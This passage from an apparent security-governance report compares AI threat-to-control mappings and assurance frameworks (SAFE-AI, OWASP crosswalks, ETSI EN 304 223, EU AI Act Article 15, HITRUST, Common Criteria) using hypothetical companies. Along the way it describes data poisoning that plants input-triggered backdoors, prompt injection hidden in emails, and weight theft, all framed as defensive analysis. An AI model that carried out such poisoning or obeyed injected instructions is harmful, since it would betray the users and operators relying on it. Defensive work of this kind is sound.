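MITRE published a fuller mapping nine months before NIST's outline. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, divide an AI system into four elements:

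- the *environment*, which includes the network, computing hardware and storage;
- the *AI platform*, meaning the operating system, the application and the AI software;
- the *AI model*;
- the *AI data* used for training and tuning.

They require every risk to be addressed in at least one element. For each threat, a row in their main table explains the concern, lists SP 800-53 controls under each element, and describes the remaining risk. The row for data poisoning contains the following.

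| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Concern | An attacker corrupts an outside dataset, or gets into the system and alters stored data. This could plant a backdoor that a chosen input later triggers |
| Environment | SC-07 (boundary protection), SC-08 (protection of data in transit) |
| AI platform | None |
| AI model | SC-08 |
| AI data | AC-14 (what people may do without logging in), CM-07 (switching off unneeded functions), SC-08, SI-04 (monitoring), SI-10 (input validation) |
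| Residual risk | The data used as the standard for validation may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data |

Suppose company B fine-tunes its model on customers' ratings of its answers. Protection in transit (SC-08) would stop an outsider from changing a rating on its way to the server. Input validation (SI-10) would reject a rating of 11 out of 10. Neither would stop a customer from submitting hundreds of false ratings in the correct format. Company B might catch them by comparing new ratings with old ones. The residual-risk entry is useful here because it prompts the team to ask whether the old ratings are a sound standard, which they would not be if the false ratings began a year ago.

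At least four of the six controls in this row are already in NIST's moderate baseline. For an organisation that has implemented that baseline, the main task is to check that its existing controls cover the training data.

In Kressel and colleagues' table, the control codes don't always match the explanations beside them. For data poisoning, they recommend continual testing but list no control for it. For model poisoning, they recommend access controls, testing and records of normal performance, but list only SR-03, a supply chain control. Other rows mention Google's DocumentAI and the IRS, the US tax authority, which suggests that part of the table was first written for one document-processing system. A company should decide whether such a row applies to its own system before copying the controls.

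For data poisoning, SAFE-AI and NIST's worked examples have no controls in common, although both draw on the same catalogue. NIST lists AC-06 and SA-11(02). SAFE-AI leaves AC-06 out of its data poisoning row but assigns it to many other threats, such as the theft and destruction of models. NIST's list is unfinished, and two of the controls in the SAFE-AI row, SI-04 and SI-10, are candidates for later inclusion, so the two sources may overlap more once NIST's list is final.

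Comparing mappings like this takes little effort and is a useful check. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, recommends comparing a language model's mappings with mappings made another way. It also recommends automatically checking that every category in the mapping exists, because language models sometimes invent plausible ones that human reviewers overlook. Both checks work equally well on mappings made by people. Here the comparison suggests that company B should use both lists, because it needs to limit who can edit its training data and to examine what those people put in.

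SAFE-AI also covers two matters that a list of controls can't settle, one of which is shared responsibility. Kressel and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's AI service usually implements part of a control and inherits the rest from the provider, so the plan has to state exactly who does which part.

SAFE-AI also supports assessment. For each control, it provides questions that assessors can ask the people who run the system, organised by the four elements. This should stop an assessor from accepting "we restrict access" when that is true of the servers but not the training data. But interviews only show what people believe about their system, so the important answers also need testing.

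### What a link between a threat and a control means

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one list to entries in another. Most crosswalks don't explain their links. A link between a threat and a control could mean any of the following.

| The control... | Meaning | Example for company B |
|---|---|---|
| prevents the threat | It stops the attack by a stated route | The serving software refuses to load a model file that someone has altered |
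| limits it | It makes the attack less likely to succeed, or less harmful | A block on large transfers hinders an engineer who wants to copy the weights |
| detects it | It reveals an attack that is under way or over | An alarm reports unusual patterns of queries |
| helps recovery | It restores the system afterwards | A clean copy of the training data lets the company retrain a poisoned model |
| is necessary | No acceptable set of controls can do without it | If anyone can edit the list of approved files, checking files against the list is pointless |
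| is sufficient | It reduces the risk to an acceptable level on its own | If the company keeps no customer prompts, nobody can steal old ones from storage |
| concerns the same topic | Both entries mention, say, access or training data | A policy on data quality appears beside data poisoning |

The first four describe what a control does. Necessity and sufficiency describe whether it is needed and whether it is enough, which depends on the route and on how much risk the company will tolerate. A control can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, Company B has to control who edits the list of approved files, but that control does nothing if the software never checks the list.

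Some crosswalks label the relationship between linked entries. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) links common weaknesses in web applications to a large private catalogue of controls. For instance, it links "Broken Access Control" to continuous monitoring with the label "Intersects With". The label is accurate because both entries partly concern the same events, but monitoring can at best reveal that someone has opened a record without permission. These labels describe how far two texts overlap, which can be a great deal even when the control doesn't stop the attack.

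A mapping is more useful if it includes a sentence explaining how the control addresses the threat than if it only links the two. In one table, RAND links a control that protects access keys and certificates to several threats, including model inversion (the reconstruction of training data through queries), and notes that the control keeps these credentials from unauthorised use. Readers can tell from this note that the control would hinder a thief with a stolen key but would do nothing about a customer who runs the same attack with their own key.

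Links also don't automatically work in reverse. OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Mappings* describes a mapping from NIST's secure development practices to OWASP's own model of software security. The SAMM team wrote this mapping under a NIST programme that records the nature of each relationship. Software then generated the reverse mapping, which is so far a plain crosswalk that shows which items are related but not how. Reversing a mapping from threats to controls can lose the same information. If every case of weight theft by an engineer calls for a limit on transfers, it doesn't follow that every limit on transfers exists because of engineers.

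### How much the OWASP crosswalk claims

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, is one of the broadest crosswalks available, connecting 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks. OWASP recommends it for finding which controls "address" a given risk and where a company has gaps.

"Address" has to be a weak verb because the frameworks are so different. A link between a vulnerability and a MITRE ATLAS technique can mean that both describe the same attack, but it cannot mean that the technique prevents anything. A link to an ATLAS mitigation could mean more. A link to an article of the EU's AI Act may mean only that a legal duty is relevant.

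An earlier edition, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, shows how such links can turn into a misleading score. It covered 41 vulnerabilities from three lists, and its table of 20 frameworks had a tick in every cell. The ticks show only that somebody wrote a mapping for each combination, so they can't help a company tell a framework that deals well with prompt injection from one that barely mentions it.

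The same edition included software meant to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds by showing the gaps left by the frameworks it had implemented. Company B could get a good score without anyone checking that any of its controls worked. OWASP also let users upload results from testing tools, and it supplied 25 sets of ready-made tests linked to the vulnerabilities. Test results are better evidence of coverage or gaps than links to the frameworks a company has implemented, especially when a test fails.

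Replacing "addresses" with a more exact verb shows what a link between a threat and a control means. "Logging addresses data leakage" could mean that logging prevents leakage, which is false, or that it detects leakage, which is true only if the log records the right events and someone reads it. If none of the verbs in the table fits, the two entries merely concern the same topic.

The crosswalk is a poor basis for claiming that a threat is covered, but it is still a good index. If company B has chosen a control and a customer asks which part of ISO/IEC 27001 it corresponds to, the crosswalk can save hours of reading. It can also suggest controls that the team hadn't considered.

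### Turning a vague control into a requirement

Suppose company B has chosen least privilege as a control against data poisoning and writes, "Access to training data must follow the principle of least privilege." This requirement is hard to fail because an engineer could defend almost any access as necessary. Two assessors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same access list.

To make the control requirement checkable, company B has to decide what the control must stop. Three employees can edit its fine-tuning data, and the threat is that one of them, or a thief using one of their accounts, inserts harmful examples. All three need their access, so the company can't remove it, but it can require two of them to agree to each change.

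| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The fine-tuning software must refuse to train on a dataset unless at least two of the three data editors have approved that exact version |
| Threat | One editor, or someone using one editor's account, poisons the fine-tuning data |
| Kind of link | Limits: the second editor may overlook a harmful example |
| Parameter | Two approvals, from different people |
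| Owner | Head of data engineering |
| Evidence | Current list of editors; signed record of each approval; log of accepted and refused training runs |
| Test | The four attempts below, on a copy of the system, every six months and after any change to the fine-tuning software |

Software can check that a model is trained on the exact version of a dataset that an editor approved. When the editor approves the dataset, the software calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Before training, it calculates the hash again and compares the two.

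The assessor then makes four attempts:

1. One editor changes a record, approves the new version alone and starts a training run. The software must refuse.
2. The same editor tries to give both approvals. The software must refuse.
3. Two editors approve a version, and the assessor changes one character before starting the run. The software must refuse.
4. Two editors approve a version and nobody changes it. The software must start training.

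The last attempt matters because software that refused everything would pass the other three. The test does not cover an administrator who can remove the check by rewriting the fine-tuning software, so company B needs a separate requirement for changes to that software.

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tested similar checks on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their software accepted only file formats that cannot run hidden code when loaded, and it compared the hash of each part of the model with a recorded value. It blocked a file in an unsafe format and a part in which the researchers had changed a single byte. It also saved signed records of its actions, so an assessor could verify them independently.

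Blocking two files is a small test, but it is fairly convincing for rules this simple. However, a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, not that the file was safe then. Nathanson and colleagues also checked for contaminated training data, and they describe those results as signals for further investigation, not as certification.

They arrived at this approach after a disappointing trial of a questionnaire, with which they tried to document Meta's Llama 3.3 models in detail for their laboratory's own AI service. Many questions required information that Meta had not released or that nobody could verify. They concluded that each question should relate to a particular threat and come with notes on why the assessor asks it, what a good answer looks like, and what the reviewer should do next. They also wanted separate questions for developers and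 for the organisations that deploy models, since neither group can answer for the other.

Company A could use the same format for its model host:

- **Question:** How often does the current model follow instructions hidden in an email, and how did you measure this?
- **Why we ask:** A stranger could use such instructions to steal customer data.
- **Good answer:** A success rate for a named model version, with a description of the test emails.
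- **Reviewer action:** If the host gives no figure, assume that the attack works and rely on the restrictions on our own tools.

The last note keeps an empty answer from going unnoticed in a file. Nathanson and colleagues similarly allow "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, which is more honest than making the person filling in the form guess.

### Choosing parameters and pass marks

Many controls in SP 800-53 have blanks that each organisation fills in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities in RA-05. NIST's outline suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. Company B still has to decide which changes are significant and how long the intervals are. "After every new version of the weights or the serving software, and at least every 30 days" would be enough, because an assessor can check it against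 the dates in a log.

Controls that work only some of the time, such as company A's screening of incoming mail, need a pass mark. Suppose the company requires its filter to catch at least 90 per cent of malicious emails and tests it on 200 of them. A pass mark of 180 would be too low, because a filter that really catches only 88 per cent would reach it fairly often by luck.

If the company wants to be reasonably sure that a filter's true rate is at least 90 per cent, it should set the pass mark at 188. A filter with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would reach that score in only about 3 per cent of tests. Some good filters will fail, but the company can make this less likely by using more test emails.

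The calculation also assumes that real attackers write emails like the ones in the test. Attackers may instead rewrite each message until it gets through, so company A still needs the restriction on its lookup tool.

### Checking coverage with a table

Once a company has several requirements, it can make a table with threats as rows and controls as columns. Each cell describes what the control does about the threat, and stays empty if the two only share a topic. Part of company B's table might look like this.

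| Threat | Login with a second factor | Block on large transfers | Approval by two data editors | Hash check when the model loads | Removal of personal data from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with only a stolen password copies the weights | Prevents | Limits | | | |
| Engineer copies the weights | | Limits | | | |
| Malicious software package sends out the weights | | Limits | | | |
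| One editor poisons the fine-tuning data | | | Limits | | |
| Intruder alters the stored weights before they go into service | | | | Prevents | |
| Customer copies the model by querying it | | | | | |
| Rental firm's technician copies the weights through the management software | | | | | |

**Uncovered threats** are the empty rows. No control in this table hinders a customer who trains a competing model on company B's answers. A block on large transfers doesn't help, because the answers are small and leave through the service's normal channel. A team that filled in cells by topic would probably have missed this, because the block sounds like a control against any theft of the model. Company B can limit how many queries each customer may send, or record that the model isn't worth copying this way and accept the risk.

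The technician's row is empty because the transfer block runs in company B's own software and can't stop a copy made through the management software. Company B therefore has to ask the rental firm for a control and for evidence that it works.

**A control that addresses no listed threat** appears in the table as an empty column. Company B removes personal data from its training data, but it fine-tunes on product manuals, which contain hardly any. Perhaps somebody copied the control from a general list. Before dropping it, the company should check whether a law or contract requires it and whether the team has overlooked a threat. If the manuals name the employees who wrote them, the control may have a purpose, and the table needs another row for that threat.

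**Defences against several threats can depend on one control.** To find these cases, the team can cover each control's column in turn and see which threats' rows become empty. Without the transfer block, company B would have no control against a dishonest engineer or a malicious package, and only one against a thief with a stolen password.

Rating threats one at a time can hide their dependence on the same control. Suppose the block stops nine attempts in ten, and both the engineer and the package try to send out the weights. If the block fails independently each time, the chance that both succeed is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If instead a misconfiguration disables the block one-tenth of the time and it otherwise stops every attempt, the chance that both succeed is 10 per cent. Each threat would get the same rating in both cases. Company B should therefore test the block more often than its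 other controls, and add a control that does not depend on it, such as running new packages on a machine without access to the weights.

The table can also correct the earlier comparison of costs and losses, which counted only the benefit of hindering the engineer. If a malicious package had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the same $3 million loss, and the block cut that chance by 30 per cent too, the block would save another $9,000 a year on average, half of its $18,000 cost.

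## How laws, standards and certificates make controls mandatory

Company B chose its own threats and wrote its own requirements, so it can drop any of them before the next launch. It loses some of that freedom under an assurance framework, which is a law, standard or certification scheme that sets requirements and specifies how an organisation shows that it meets them. Some frameworks supply a finished list of threats, while others only require the organisation to make one. To find out how much a framework demands, a company can ask who chose the threats, how strong the evidence for them had to be, and how a threat leads to a requirement. It should also ask how far it may adapt the requirement, who checks that it has met it, and what happens if it hasn't.

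### A duty to analyse threats

The broadest of these frameworks is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies. Usually known by its number, EN 304 223, it applies to AI models and systems in general, though it isn't meant for academics who build systems only for research. ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. It has 13 principles, which run from staff training to the disposal of old models, and 72 provisions. Of these, 49 contain the word "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

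Most of the content came from the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) first prepared a voluntary code of practice. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the research behind the code included a risk assessment, literature reviews and a survey of organisations, and was followed by a consultation with 12 workshops and 123 responses. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* set out the government's plan to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

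The standard's list of threats is therefore based on expert judgement and consultation, and it sets no minimum evidence for including a threat. For example, it lists both data poisoning and membership inference, although MITRE rates poisoning as Realized and membership inference only as Feasible.

Under the main provision on threats, developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems", but their threat modelling "should" address AI-specific attacks such as poisoning. Company B could therefore satisfy the literal wording with an analysis that leaves poisoning out. It would still have to meet another provision, which requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and ETSI defines data poisoning as an adversarial attack. But an assessor can't check whether a system "withstands" an attack without knowing how strong the attack is and how many failures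 are tolerable.

A later provision gives operators more discretion. They must apply controls to the risks they find, but may take cost into account "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". If company A found the hidden-email attack and decided that restricting its lookup tool was too expensive, it could still claim to comply. The standard would still require it to document risks and mitigation strategies when deciding whether to create the system.

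Several provisions pair a firm duty with a softer one that the duty needs in order to be useful.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Testing | Test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Outside providers | Carry out due diligence | Ensure that the provider follows the standard |
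| Recovery | Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |
| Updates | Provide security updates where possible | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

A company that does only what the middle column requires could end up with logs that nobody reads. A customer that wants more can write the right-hand column into its contract.

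Other provisions are easy to check as written. Developers must release hashes for the model components they pass on, so that recipients can detect tampering. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell operators about it. That duty would help company A, which otherwise depends on what its model host chooses to disclose. Company B counts as both a developer and an operator, because ETSI's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model.

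EN 304 223 has a principle on securing infrastructure, but none of its provisions mentions firmware or accelerators. ETSI has also written documents to accompany the standard, including TS 104 033, a specification for the platforms that AI runs on. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), TS 104 033 bans remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, and calls for accelerators to keep different customers' work apart. Company B would want its rental firm to meet both requirements.

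**Checking compliance** is the least developed part. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing systems against EN 304 223. In January 2026, an article by the British trade association techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, described that document as still in development. Without a shared method, two assessors could test the same provision differently and both report that a company complies. That month, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, which describes automated, continuing assessment of AI systems. The method is general, so it doesn't define what counts as passing each provision of EN 304 223.

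Ignoring the standard has no legal consequences. National standards bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this duty does not apply to companies. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

In practice, the pressure to comply is more likely to come from customers. The AI Standards Hub suggests citing the standard in supplier requirements and procurement. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security services. Of these, 86 per cent knew of the standard and about half referred to the UK code or the standard in their work. These firms have a commercial reason to know about security standards, so the figures don't show how many AI developers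 comply. Seventy per cent said demand from clients would encourage them to offer more services, and 51 per cent said legislation would.

A voluntary standard can also become law. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* gives the example of Australia, where rules based on an earlier ETSI standard became mandatory for internet-connected consumer devices on 4 March 2026. If a government did the same with EN 304 223, it would have to decide what to do about the provision on cost and risk tolerance, because a legal duty is hard to enforce if a company can set it aside by citing its own risk tolerance.

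### A duty to achieve a result

The EU's AI Act places its strictest security duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, or as a safety component in some regulated products. The CV-screening model in NIST's example would be high-risk, but Company A's support agent probably is not.

Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. The lawmakers themselves chose five kinds of problem that security measures must address "where appropriate":

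- poisoning of training data;
- poisoning of pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The Act sets no minimum level of evidence for any of these five. Security measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider could argue that one of them is irrelevant to its system, and an authority could disagree.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Older guides that give August 2026 are out of date.

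The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, would turn Article 15's general requirements into steps. It comes from CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and selects measures. For each of the five kinds of problem listed in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on preventing it, detecting it, responding to it, resolving it and limiting its effects. It also covers testing, including what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and has a clause on threats specific to generative AI.

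If a technique in the draft is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another but must justify the choice in its technical documentation. This seems a better compromise than ETSI's appeal to corporate risk tolerance, because an authority can later read the justification.

Two gaps would still matter to the employer with the CV-screening model. First, Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", but the recruiter who records false interview results is an employee with permission to record them. The employer could argue that the security duty doesn't cover the recruiter, although the Act names data poisoning without limiting who does it. Second, the draft leaves conventional security of the computers the model runs on to other standards, so following the draft alone would not stop a thief with a stolen password.

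National bodies received the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, and its listing gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Publication alone won't give the standard special legal weight. Mueck (2026) explains in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* that a harmonised standard creates a "presumption of conformity" once the EU lists it in its Official Journal. This means authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

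For most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the first serious outside check may come only after something has gone wrong. Some biometric systems may need an outside body, and AI in regulated products goes through the assessment for that product. National authorities can investigate afterwards, order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

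### A duty to name the attacker

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". These developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI explains one way to do this.

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter writes a security goal, which names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also account for what the developer's models can do now and are likely to do soon. The developer then adopts the measures listed in an appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives. The measures mainly protect unreleased model weights, including from theft by staff.

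This is the named-attacker rule, except that a regulator reads the developer's answer. It shares the rule's main weakness, because the developer decides whether it "expects" a state to attack and would save a great deal of money by leaving states out. Still, a written goal gives the European Commission something definite to challenge, unlike a general promise of adequate security.

The code exempts a model from these security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes more sense for theft than for tampering, because tampering can harm customers no matter how capable the model is.

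Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, again up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Company B's fine-tuning is modest, so it almost certainly falls outside these rules, though it can still borrow the idea of a security goal.

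### Lists chosen by consensus

HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying information security in healthcare, offers a certificate for the security of deployed AI systems. Its framework consists of requirement statements that an assessor can check one by one. In the draft that accompanied version 11.4.0 of the framework, HITRUST mapped the statements for this certificate to 13 threats.

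| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Availability | Denial of AI service |
| Attacks through input | Prompt injection; evasion; model inversion; model extraction and theft |
| Poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Supply chain | Compromised training datasets from outside; compromised models or code from outside |
| Inherent to language models | Confabulation (false statements presented as fact); disclosure of sensitive information; excessive agency; harmful code |

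The last group is unusual because its threats need no attacker. It includes Company A's worry that its agent will send one customer's order to another, whereas Article 15's security duty is about resistance to outsiders. None of the 13 threats concerns the computing hardware.

To choose the threats, HITRUST compared 22 publications by standards bodies, governments, companies and others. It removed threats that didn't concern the security of deployed systems and those that affected only organisations using someone else's AI. It then looked for threats that the sources generally treated as serious, judging this "by consensus and heavy discussion", and set aside those the sources omitted or barely covered. HITRUST also interviewed some of the publications' authors and consulted a working group.

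Comparing sources reduces the influence of any one organisation's opinions, but it measures how much people have written about a threat, which is only loosely related to how often anyone carries it out. A new attack will score badly because few people have had time to discuss it, and a threat can score well because authors repeat one another. Three of the four sources whose content HITRUST had built into its framework came from OWASP, and the fourth was MITRE ATLAS. ETSI also cites the OWASP AI Exchange and ATLAS in its principle on threats. When several frameworks list the same threat, a company should not count each of them as separate evidence.

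A company that wants the certificate can't leave out a threat just because it doubts that anyone would attempt it. It can leave out threats that don't apply to its kind of model, since HITRUST marks each one as relevant to predictive, rule-based or generative AI. An approved outside assessor tests the controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. A company that fails may lose a customer who insisted on the certificate. HITRUST planned in version 12 to add requirements for organisations that only use AI, so an applicant should confirm which version its assessor will apply.

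The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix starts with controls, which it groups into 18 domains, from audit to the management of laptops and phones. It labels the controls with the kinds of threat they address, so an organisation can use the matrix without asking whether a particular threat is credible.

The matrix is most useful for dividing work among companies, because it assigns duties to model providers, firms that offer models as a managed service, application providers, cloud providers and customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) counts a company that distributes fine-tuned models as a model provider, so its guidance applies to company B. Company A would find its own duties under application providers, and what to ask of its host under model providers.

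The division is less informative for some controls than for others. One control requires independent assessments "according to relevant standards at least annually", and its advice to model providers repeats the advice to all providers almost word for word. An auditor can easily verify the yearly interval, but somebody still has to decide which standards are relevant. The next control is more specific and requires further assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge, with model providers expected to concentrate on training data, bias and robustness.

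A provider can publish a self-assessment against the matrix or seek outside certification. If an audit finds a fault, the matrix requires a corrective action plan with priorities based on risk. The Cloud Security Alliance advises providers to confirm the repair with a follow-up assessment, which may include trying the attack again. The matrix sets no penalties, so a customer who wants them has to put them in the contract.

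### Tracing every threat to a requirement

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, require a complete chain of reasoning from threats to controls. Governments and companies have used them for decades, mostly for products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment. The vendor writes a document called a *security target*, and an independent laboratory evaluates the product against it.

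Suppose a vendor sells a storage device that will hold company B's weights. One chain in its security target might read as follows.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An intruder alters a stored model file |
| Objective | The device detects any change to a file before releasing it |
| Requirement | Monitor stored data for integrity errors (FDP_SDI.2 in the standard's catalogue). Compare each file with its recorded hash. If they differ, refuse to release the file and alert an administrator |
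| Assumption | Administrators are trustworthy and follow their instructions |

The catalogue gives the general requirement with blanks, much as SP 800-53 does, and the vendor fills in what to monitor and what the device must do when it finds an error.

Every threat has to lead to at least one objective, and every objective for the product to at least one requirement. The tracing also runs backwards, so an objective or requirement that serves no purpose counts as a fault. Company B looked for both faults in its own coverage table by checking for empty rows and columns. The vendor must also explain in words, not just with a tick in a crosswalk, why the objectives are enough to counter each threat, and the laboratory checks the explanation.

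The laboratory then tries to break the product. To decide whether an attack counts, it scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attack needs. The product can pass despite an attack that scores above the level chosen for the certificate. This is the clearest test of credibility in any of these frameworks, although it measures only how hard an attack is and leaves out whether anyone has a reason to try it.

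A large weakness of this tracing is that it starts from the threats the vendor wrote down. The Common Criteria don't prescribe how to find threats, and a vendor can exclude one by assuming it won't occur. If the vendor assumes that administrators are trustworthy, the storage device needs no defence against a dishonest one. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed a non-hostile community of users. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance to anyone who connected the system to the internet.

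A *protection profile* partly solves this. It is a ready-made set of threats, assumptions and requirements for one type of product, often written by a government or a group of buyers. A vendor that claims to meet the profile has to address the threats it lists. Buyers can compare products evaluated against the same profile, though they should read its assumptions first.

The EU runs its own certification scheme, EUCC, based on the Common Criteria. *EUCC certification scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes supporting documents that specify methods for consistent evaluations. In February 2025, the testing company atsec announced that it had become the scheme's first accredited assessment body. It could immediately evaluate products at the "substantial" level of assurance but needed a further authorisation for the "high" level. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system certified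 under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Article 15 requirements that its certificate covers, once the EU has listed the scheme for this purpose.

An evaluation takes months and applies to one version of a product, so it suits chips, firmware and storage devices much better than an AI service whose developers change the model or its instructions every week. Company B would gain more from asking for certified components to run its system on than from trying to certify the system itself.

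### Fixed lists against tailoring

A framework can set the same list of threats for every applicant, as HITRUST does, or leave each organisation to work out its own, as ETSI largely does. The choice affects how much a customer can learn from a certificate or a claim of compliance.

A fixed list lets a customer compare two suppliers and tells an auditor what to look for. The applicant can't negotiate over which threats are credible, which saves time and removes the temptation to play down threats to avoid controls. But the list becomes outdated, and every dated source behind HITRUST's 13 threats is from 2024 or earlier, while ATLAS has grown quickly since then. A fixed list can also waste money by requiring controls against threats that a particular system barely faces.

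Broad threat entries stay useful longer than detailed ones. "Prompt injection" in a list from 2024 still covers an attack that hides text in an email in 2026. The tests and requirements under that entry go out of date much sooner, because attackers change their wording and developers give agents new tools. A certifier could therefore keep its list of threats stable for a few years, so that certificates remain comparable, and revise the tests several times a year.

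Tailoring avoids the waste and the delay, because company A needn't write controls for weights it doesn't hold and company B can add a threat on the day it learns of it. But the organisation that would pay for a control also decides whether the threat is credible, and even an honest team can misjudge this.

There is a better arrangement than either extreme. The framework fixes the threats that every organisation must answer, lets each organisation choose its controls, and requires evidence for any threat it excludes. For company B, an exclusion might read:

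> Model inversion is excluded because the fine-tuning data consists only of product manuals that the company has already published. The evidence is the list of source files, which someone outside the fine-tuning team checked on 3 November 2026. The exclusion ends if anyone adds unpublished or personal data.

An assessor can check this in an hour, but could not check a statement like "Not considered a material risk". The draft standard for Article 15 comes fairly close to this arrangement, because the Act specifies the kinds of problem and the provider must justify alternative measures in writing.

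Someone other than the organisation should approve its decisions to exclude threats. A certifier is well placed to do this because it reviews many applicants and can notice patterns that no single company could. For example, if 30 of 40 companies exclude the same threat, either the threat doesn't belong on the common list or the companies have copied a convenient argument from one another.

How much freedom a framework gives companies to choose their own controls should also depend on who would be harmed. A company can be left to decide how to guard against a theft that would mainly hurt the company itself. If the harm would fall on customers or strangers, a fixed requirement is safer, even if it is sometimes wasteful. By this test, ETSI's provision on cost gives operators too much freedom over harm to other people.

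The frameworks compare as follows.

| Framework | Who chose the threats | Test of credibility | How a threat becomes binding | Room to tailor | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | UK government and ETSI name examples; each organisation makes its own analysis | None stated | Operators must apply controls to the risks they find | Wide: cost and risk tolerance count | Nobody by default; a customer or auditor may | Nothing in law; possible loss of a contract |
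| AI Act, Article 15 | EU lawmakers named five kinds of problem | None stated; measures must suit the risks | Legal duty; a draft standard sets out the steps | Moderate: the provider must justify its choices | Usually the provider, with authorities able to investigate | Fines; correction or withdrawal of the system |
| EU code of practice | The developer names the attackers, including some that the code specifies | The attackers the developer expects | Listed measures, or substitutes with the same objective | Moderate: the developer sets much of the goal | European Commission | Fines under the AI Act |
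| HITRUST | HITRUST, from 22 publications | Consensus and heavy discussion | Requirement statements mapped to 13 threats | Narrow: mainly by type of model | Approved assessor, then HITRUST | No certificate |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | None for individual threats | Controls assigned to each role | Moderate: by role and risk | The provider itself or an outside auditor | Corrective action plan; contract penalties if agreed |
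| Common Criteria | The vendor, or the writers of a protection profile | Difficulty of the attack | Threat traced to an objective, then to a requirement | Wide without a profile, narrow with one | Independent laboratory and certification body | No certificate |

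## Worked example: compute compromise

Compute compromise is any unauthorised use, observation, alteration or disabling of the hardware, firmware or management software that a model runs on. Examples include a criminal using company B's accelerators for a weekend to mine cryptocurrency, and a foreign agency hiding code in a server's firmware and using it to alter the model a year later. The class is too broad for a single rating. Reports of stolen computing time would give the whole class the top rating for evidence, although the case for the firmware attack rests mostly on argument. The two attacks also need different controls.

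The class divides into six entries according to what the attacker gains and what access that requires. In the table, a tenant is a customer who shares a data centre with others. Orchestration software decides which jobs run on which machines. A management controller is a small, separate computer inside a server that administrators use to restart or update the server remotely.

| Entry | What the attacker gains | Access needed |
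|---|---|---|
| Theft of computing time | Free computing to use or resell | A way to submit jobs, or a stolen key to a paid service |
| Reading another tenant's data or model from shared hardware | Prompts, training data or parts of a model | A program on the same machine, at the same time or soon afterwards |
| Theft of model weights from the cluster | A working copy of the model | Permission to read the weights or a saved copy, and a way to send them out |
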